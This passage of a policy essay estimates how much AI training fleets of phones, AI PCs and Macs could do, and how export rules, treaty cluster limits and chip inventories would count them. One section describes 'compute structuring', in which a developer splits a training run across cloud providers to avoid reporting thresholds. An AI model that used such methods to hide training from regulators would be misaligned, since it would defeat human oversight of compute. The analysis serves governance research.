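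A neural processor's TOPS rating hardly affects how fast it can generate text. Generating 19 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model takes 0.3 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the 35 TOPS in recent iPhones. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would not raise the maximum generation speed, but using a mixture-of-experts model would, because the chip then reads fewer weights for each token.

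Writing several answers at once also helps, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each answer needs its own memory for the tokens written so far. In a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 tokens take about 0.66 GB in 16-bit numbers. The phone has room for about three answers of that length alongside the 4-bit weights, while an H100 has room for about 97 alongside 16-bit weights.

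If we include the time to read this extra data, the phone could generate at most 39 tokens per second in total, and the H100 about 4,100. One H100 matches about 105 phones for generation, compared with nearly 400 iPhones for training. Generation suits phones better than training does, although heat and software could easily remove that advantage.

INTELLECT-2 shows how much generation a larger model needs. In its main run, contributors took about 29 minutes to generate a full set of rollouts. If the rollouts averaged 6,000 tokens, in line with the lengths the researchers requested, the contributors generated about 14,000 tokens per second. Matching that rate would take about 1,600 thin laptops, each generating one answer at a time at its theoretical maximum speed.

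#### Keeping the weights up to date

INTELLECT-2's contributors received 62 GB of new weights at about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, which Miahi gives as the typical home speed worldwide, each update would take 83 minutes. Even a commercial connection can be too slow. In an example from Wei (2026), sending new weights at 1 gigabit per second takes 128 seconds, while generating the rollouts takes 45 seconds.

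Sending only the changes largely solves this problem. Reinforcement learning usually changes each weight very slightly, and most of these changes disappear when the weights are rounded to 8 bits. In the Pluralis run, typically 0.55% of the 8-bit weights changed between versions. The Macs therefore downloaded about 82 MB for each new version instead of 9 GB. Downloading 82 MB takes about seven seconds on a typical home connection.

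Training a LoRA adapter also reduces the download, but not always by enough. In *Train High, Ship Low*, Li, Ju and Voigt (2026) used a large adapter (139.5 MB) for a 1.7-billion-weight model. Sending it at 62.5 megabits per second takes about 18 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds of computation in each update. They instead sent compressed gradients, which each machine used to update its own copy of the adapter.

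This reduced the data to 1.6% of the adapter's size, or about 2 MB. The model solved 81.6% of logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% when the machines received the full adapter, a difference small enough to be chance. The machines generating rollouts need extra memory for the optimizer's averages, but only for the adapter's weights.

So home internet is fast enough for a model that already fits on the device, but the phone's own speed may be more of a problem. At 4 tokens per second, a warm phone takes 25 minutes to generate a 6,000-token answer. The Pluralis trainer released new weights about every ten minutes and rejected rollouts more than three versions old, so the phone would only just finish in time.

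#### Copies that answer differently

Quantisation slightly changes the probability of each token, so a quantised copy may choose different words from the model being trained. The model is then trained on answers it might not have given, which can make training unstable. INTELLECT-2 avoided this by having contributors use 16-bit weights, and its checks could detect quantised copies, so a phone with a 4-bit copy would have failed them.

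Miahi measured the difference for 8-bit weights by having the trainer score the same tokens the Macs had generated. The trainer's probability differed from the Mac's by more than 20% in relative terms for 6.5% of tokens. The share was 3.1% when the model ran in 16 bits on the B200 itself.

Most of these tokens were unlikely, so even a tiny difference in probability was large as a percentage. The two probabilities differed by more than 0.2 for only 0.08% of the Macs' tokens. The software ignored tokens with such large differences if learning from them would have pushed the two models further apart. The run remained stable, which is good evidence that 8-bit rollouts can work.

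The evidence doesn't extend to 4-bit weights, which a phone would need to hold an 8-billion-weight model. In 8 bits, that model takes more than 8 GB, but a 4-bit copy would fit in the iPhone's 6 GB. With 8-bit weights, a phone could hold a model of about 4 billion weights and still have memory left to generate a few answers. No published training run appears to have used phones for rollouts at either precision.

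### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Phones can generate it without constant updates to the model, and a quantised copy can be acceptable because developers can judge the finished text directly. Memory and bandwidth still limit the model's size and speed.

A million phones each generating 4 tokens per second for eight hours would produce about 115 billion tokens. About 1,000 H100s could match that at the limit calculated above. The text would also come from a model with only 8 billion weights, so a developer with access to a larger model might not want it.

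Laptops can run better models. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists models with 27 and 31 billion weights among the best that a top MacBook Pro could run in 2026. Developers can also split a larger model across several machines, as Prime Intellect did for its SYNTHETIC-2 project, but the machines then have to exchange data while generating text.

### What should count as training capacity

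Federated learning is training, so it should count, although it has involved very little arithmetic so far. Rollouts should count too, since they are a large part of the work in reinforcement learning and the run can't continue without them. But TOPS is the wrong unit for rollouts. Tokens per second for a particular model, along with the speed of the central hardware that does the training, would be much more informative.

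Synthetic data is harder to classify, because developers can use the same text to train several models or never use it at all. Counting the text used to train a particular model makes more sense than treating every device that could generate such text as training capacity.

| Work | Practical now | Possible, but not clearly shown | Fails on phones and ordinary laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Keyboard models with millions of weights; adapters for 1 billion weights in small tests | Adapters for 3–4 billion weights on good phones | Updating all the weights of a large model |
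| Rollouts | Macs, for a model with 8 billion weights | Phones with 4 billion weights; 32 GB laptops with 32 billion | Models with hundreds of billions of weights |
| Synthetic data | Small models on phones; about 30 billion weights on top laptops | Large fleets of phones with 8 billion weights | Text from the largest models at a useful speed |

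## Estimating what a fleet of devices could train

Suppose millions of people did lend their devices to one training run. The training it could do is a product of five factors:

training compute = devices taking part × sustained training rate × time × share able to hold their part of the model × efficiency after communication

Time is the number of hours per day multiplied by the number of days. The result is in FLOP, so readers can compare it directly with a legal threshold or the compute used in a known training run.

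The sustained rate is the best-measured factor. Geyko and colleagues trained the same adapter three times on an iPhone 17 Pro, and the slowest run took only 5% longer than the fastest. They also found the phone's memory limit. Researchers have measured communication losses only for small numbers of model copies and for networks of graphics cards. The hours and the number of participants are guesses, because nobody has asked millions of people to train a language model on their phones.

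### Phones

An iPhone 17 Pro sustains a little over 1 trillion FLOP per second, so it does about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in an eight-hour night. On arithmetic alone, 3.3 million of these phones would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 nights. About 2,900 H100s running day and night at 40% utilisation would reach it in 100 days.

A fleet of 3.3 million phones is plausible. Apple sells that many iPhones in about five days, and Kryś and colleagues note that Folding@home had 4.8 million CPUs at its peak, besides its graphics chips. If arithmetic capacity were the only constraint, a popular volunteer project could train a model that EU law presumes to pose systemic risk, but the other factors make this much harder.

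**Rate.** The iPhone 17 Pro is a flagship, and its measured rate comes from adapter training. Nobody has measured full training at scale on a phone, so applying that rate to full training is an assumption. Without a cooler, the newer Snapdragon phone that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged about 0.39 trillion FLOP per second. Like the iPhone figure, this leaves out the repeated forward pass. Half a trillion FLOP per second seems fair for a mix of recent high-end phones, but it would be far too high for all phones.

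**Time.** Six hours of training a night is a guess that allows for late bedtimes, forgotten chargers and poor Wi-Fi. It can be too low by at most a factor of four, since even a phone that never left its charger could train only 24 hours a day.

**Memory.** By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP suits a model with about 290 billion weights, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens (6 × P × 20P = 10²⁵, where P is the number of weights). The training state takes 4.6 terabytes. No phone can hold that much, so if every phone has to hold a whole copy, the whole estimate is zero.

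The phones could train the 375-million-weight model that fits on one phone, but using 10²⁵ FLOP to train it would take 4.4 quadrillion tokens, about 300 times the 15 trillion in the earlier 70-billion-weight example. Each copy of a model large enough to make good use of 10²⁵ FLOP has to be spread over at least 770 phones, each with 6 GB of free memory, and over more once activations are included. This estimate is based on the assumption that half the phones have that much memory free.

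**Communication.** If half of the 3.3 million phones are usable and each copy of the model takes 770 phones, there would be about 2,100 copies. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, in which training becomes 1.5 times less efficient with every eightfold increase in copies, implies that the phones would need about 4.5 times as much compute as a data centre to learn the same amount. If they also spend half their time waiting for data or for missing partners, about a tenth of the usable phones' compute is left. This estimate may be too high, because the graphics cards in Pluralis' public run achieved little of their rated speed.

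Applied in turn to 3.3 million phones over 100 nights, the factors give:

| Factor | Value | Compute remaining, FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro for eight hours a night | 1.05 TFLOP/s | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Measured rate, assumed hours |
| Mix of recent high-end phones | 0.5 TFLOP/s | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Between two measured phones |
| Shorter nights | 6 hours | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Guess |
| Phones with enough memory | 50% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Guess, from one measured limit |
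| Efficiency after communication | 10% | 1.8 × 10²³ | Extrapolation and a guess |

About 52 H100s would do as much useful training in the same 100 days. With these values, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 185 million phones. The actual number would be higher, because a larger fleet would hold more copies of the model and lose more training as those copies drifted apart.

Communication reduces the estimate more than any other factor in the table, but memory can reduce it to zero if the design puts a whole copy of the model on each phone. The number of participants has the widest range. It could be anywhere from the 5 million processors of Folding@home to the 4.5 billion smartphones in use, a factor of 900, and benchmarks can't narrow that range.

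The efficiency factor also needs care when comparing a fleet's compute with a legal threshold, because thresholds count all training operations, including those that teach the model little. Training copies of the model that drift apart therefore adds to the count, though time spent waiting does not. For legal purposes, the fleet in the table would have used about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, five times its useful compute. A badly organised run could in principle cross a threshold without producing a model that is cause for concern.

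### AI PCs and large-memory Macs

Intel has shipped nearly 100 million AI PCs. If each could train at 1 trillion FLOP per second for eight hours a night, they would do 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 nights, almost three times California's threshold. This assumes that every owner takes part and that nothing is lost to memory or communication.

The low rate in the table below, 0.3 trillion, is about what Rösti and Franz's results on an AMD laptop suggest. The central rate is close to results from a MacBook Pro and from the M4's Neural Engine. The high rate assumes much better software that also uses the laptop's GPU. Participation ranges from one in a thousand owners to one in ten.

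For the Macs, 10,000 is the number of machines that take part. The low rate is what the M3 Ultra achieved in full fine-tuning. Smaller Macs would reach about the same rate at best. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) measured 15.0 trillion FLOP per second on an M4 Max Mac Studio in plain FP16 matrix multiplication, and real training would be slower. The high rate assumes that every machine is an M5 Ultra.

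| | AI PCs, low | AI PCs, central | AI PCs, high | Macs, low | Macs, central | Macs, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices taking part | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sustained rate, TFLOP/s | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 30 | 60 |
| Hours per day | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Share able to hold their part | 25% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Efficiency | 5% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
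| Useful FLOP in 100 days | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s that would match it | 0.2 | 32 | 6,800 | 7 | 61 | 760 |

The low and high columns multiply together five pessimistic or five optimistic guesses, so their results are the limits of what is plausible, and the true figure is unlikely to be near either.

Ten thousand Macs could do more training than a million laptops in the central case. Each Mac is 30 times as fast as a laptop and can work for twice as long. It can also hold a whole model with 28 billion weights, so the Macs don't have to pass activations to one another. Each Mac holds a separate copy in this case, and the extrapolation to 10,000 copies leaves 17% of the compute usable, which the table rounds up.

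Grouping the Macs would help. If they were in 50 offices of 200 machines, and each office's network were fast enough to average gradients at every step, each office could train a single copy of the model, making only 50 copies in total. The same extrapolation then leaves about 47%, close to the high value. An organisation that owns its Macs could arrange this, unlike strangers with one Mac each.

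### The largest known training run

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure is very uncertain, since Epoch AI based it largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Here is what each target would take over 100 days:

| Target | iPhone 17 Pros, arithmetic alone | Phones, with all the central values | H100s at 40% utilisation |
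|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 million | 185 million | 2,900 |
| California threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 million | 1.9 billion | 29,000 |
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 170 million | 9.3 billion | 146,000 |

The last row asks for twice as many high-end phones as there are smartphones of any kind in use.

Data centres reach these numbers quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could do 10²⁵ FLOP in ten hours and repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

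But strong models may need less compute than the largest training runs use. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below 10²⁶ FLOP include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits algorithms for much of the recent progress. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

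This matters for pooled devices because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the target, without anyone buying more chips. The next day, backslashN (2026) started a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, about the worry that unmonitored compute may soon be enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also guessed that newer methods could match that model with a third of the compute. If so, the target is about 10²⁶ FLOP, still some 500 times the central estimate for 3.3 million phones or 10,000 Macs. Anyone with unmonitored data-centre chips is in a much better position to benefit from better algorithms.

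### How to be wrong by a factor of 320,000

Take the four billion TOPS that Intel announced for its AI PCs and multiply by 100 days. The result is 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 70 times Grok 4's training compute. The central estimate for the same PCs is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. These corrections account for the whole difference:

| Correction | Divide by |
|---|---|
| INT8 operations to 16-bit FLOP | 2 |
| Peak rate to sustained training rate | 20 |
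| All day to six hours | 4 |
| Every owner to one in a hundred | 100 |
| Every device to those with enough memory | 2 |
| Separate devices to one training run | 10 |

The usual mistakes are easy to make because each of them looks like ordinary addition or multiplication.

INT8 TOPS and floating-point rates measure different operations, so adding them doesn't give a meaningful total. An iPhone with 35 INT8 TOPS in its Neural Engine and 2 trillion FP32 FLOP per second in its GPU does not have 37 teraflops of compute. Converting to H100-equivalents can also mix precisions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by dense 8-bit speed, but uses 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit operations. If the M4 Max's GPU falls in that group, its 15 trillion FLOP per second count as 0.008 of an H100. Comparing 16-bit rates on both sides, which is what matters for most training,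 gives 0.015.

A device's peak rate overstates the rate it can sustain in training. The factor of 20 in the table corrects for this, and covers both low utilisation and heat. Better software could shrink the factor, but a forecast that it will disappear needs an explanation of how a thin laptop would get rid of the heat.

**Counting old devices at new ratings** can seriously inflate nominal totals. Counting a Meteor Lake NPU at 40 TOPS gives it four times its real rating, and many phones in use have no large NPU. The table avoids this error because it uses a measured training rate instead of the rating.

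You can't tell from a fleet's total memory or FLOP whether its devices can work on the same model. If each of the 3.3 million phones had 6 GB to spare, together they would have about 20,000 terabytes of memory for training, over 4,000 times what the 290-billion-weight model needs, but no single phone could hold one of the model's layers.

### What export rules and treaty proposals measure

US export controls on AI chips use a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's dense TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, for whichever number format gives the highest result. The M4's 38-TOPS Neural Engine scores 38 × 8 = 304. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or nearly 16,000.

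Multiplying by the bit length avoids some of the confusion above, because a chip that runs FP16 at half its INT8 speed gets the same score in both formats. The Commerce Department's October 2023 rule controls chips that score 4,800 or more. It also covers some slower chips, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. A phone's NPU would need 600 TOPS to reach 4,800, more than eight times the rating implied for the iPhone 18 Pro.

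Large-memory Macs also fall below the line. The M5 Ultra's GPU, at an estimated 120 to 140 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, scores about 1,900 to 2,200, roughly seven times the score of the M4's Neural Engine and an eighth of an H100's. The score does not account for the Mac's 512 GB of memory, which is the main reason to train on one.

The export measure applies to each chip separately, so it treats a million chips below the threshold the same as one. Treaty proposals usually apply to clusters instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would move any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

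Sixteen H100-equivalents is a reasonable limit for data-centre chips, but it gives strange results for neural processors. By INT8 ratings, about 640 laptops at 50 TOPS each would exceed it, so most large companies would own several illegal "clusters" of laptops that staff use for email. For M5 Ultras, compared at 16 bits, the limit is around 120 machines, and a firm that buys that many and wires them together may well intend to use them for AI. The 200 M4 Max Mac Studios at Skywalker Sound would count as only about three H100s.

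The draft's training limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but the central estimates for all three fleets are still five to ten times too small to reach it in 100 days. The high estimate for the Macs exceeds the limit, and the high estimate for the AI PCs is more than 20 times the limit.

### Who could switch the training off

Who runs the pool also matters to a regulator. Kryś and colleagues separate distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips in several places, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the chips and nobody is in charge. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the risks differ. A regulator can still order an organisation that runs its model across five data centres to stop, but there may be nobody to order in a true peer-to-peer network, where machines assign and check one another's work.

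They raise a related problem called compute structuring. A developer who wants to avoid attention can split one run into smaller jobs with different cloud providers, so that no provider sees enough to report. Low-communication training makes this easier because the jobs rarely exchange data, and a developer could make the exchanges even rarer to hide the pattern.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay relevant, because new methods change where people can use computing power but not how much of it training takes, and large companies can adopt any technique that works for volunteers. They suggest extending the controls to memory bandwidth, memory latency and the networking equipment inside servers, all areas where phones fall short.

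At the time of the 2025 paper, no training network had become fully decentralised. This would be particularly hard to achieve with phones. CLEAVE needs a central server for the weights, and devices that generate rollouts need a central trainer. A pool of iPhones would also depend on Apple, which decides which apps its store carries and whether they may train in the background. So at least one company could switch off a network of iPhones, which may not be true of a network of gaming PCs.

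Gaming PCs would also bring much more computing power. Kryś and colleagues calculate that 280,000 graphics chips supplied about 94% of the FLOP in Folding@home, and 4.8 million CPUs supplied most of the rest. Graphics chips would probably supply a similar share in an AI network. The tests that measured 15 trillion FLOP per second on the M4 Max measured 119 trillion on a single Nvidia RTX 5080 gaming card. The slides by Kryś and colleagues list the smallest "useful unit of compute" for decentralised training as an open question. The evidence about memory and communication suggests that a phone is too small to be useful for pretraining a large model, but a 512 GB Mac is big enough.

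### Should an inventory of AI chips include them?

A treaty that limits AI training needs some record of where the chips are. An inventory without neural processors would ignore billions of devices whose combined rated performance could exceed that of all data-centre chips. If software improved and many owners contributed their devices to training, the inventory would miss that capacity. A thorough inspector might therefore prefer to count every chip.

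But counting these devices would make the inventory worse. On Jarich's assumptions, phones alone would add five times the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI chips. Most of the declared total would then be hardware that can't take part in a large training run, and a missing data centre would be harder to notice. Checking the numbers would mean tracking people's phones, which few countries would accept.

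Inspectors also have larger gaps to close than consumer devices. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Even on the estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the remaining 56% would be about 11 million. The central cases for phones, AI PCs and Macs each come to between 30 and 60 H100s, or at most eight servers, so finding one or two hidden racks would do more for a treaty than registering a million laptops.

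Regulators would do better to leave neural processors out of chip inventories and keep the limits on training compute, which apply to any hardware. They can then watch for the few events that would change the estimate. One is a change by Apple, Google or Microsoft that lets apps train in the background on a large share of their devices. Only a company of that kind could plausibly enrol 185 million phones, and a regulator could ask it whether it was doing so. Another is a public pretraining run that gets most of its computing power from phones. A run of even 10²² FLOP would be surprising, and it would replace several of the guesses above with measurements.

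Limits on training compute have weaknesses, as Anthropic's disclosure shows, and AI companies are discussing other measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) weighs limits based on pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Such a limit would apply equally to a model trained on phones. But it would not capture any gains from reinforcement learning, and consumer devices are better at generating rollouts for reinforcement learning than at pretraining.

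Large-memory Macs belong in an inventory once there are enough of them in one place. A single Mac Studio is no more of a concern than a gaming PC, but a hundred or more on a fast network can pretrain a small model or fine-tune a large one. A buyer who can't get H100s can still get these Macs, because each chip scores less than half of the export limit. Registering clusters by their combined speed and memory would cover these Macs without including people's phones. Apple's sales records would also help identify such clusters, since very few customers buy 512 GB machines by the hundred.
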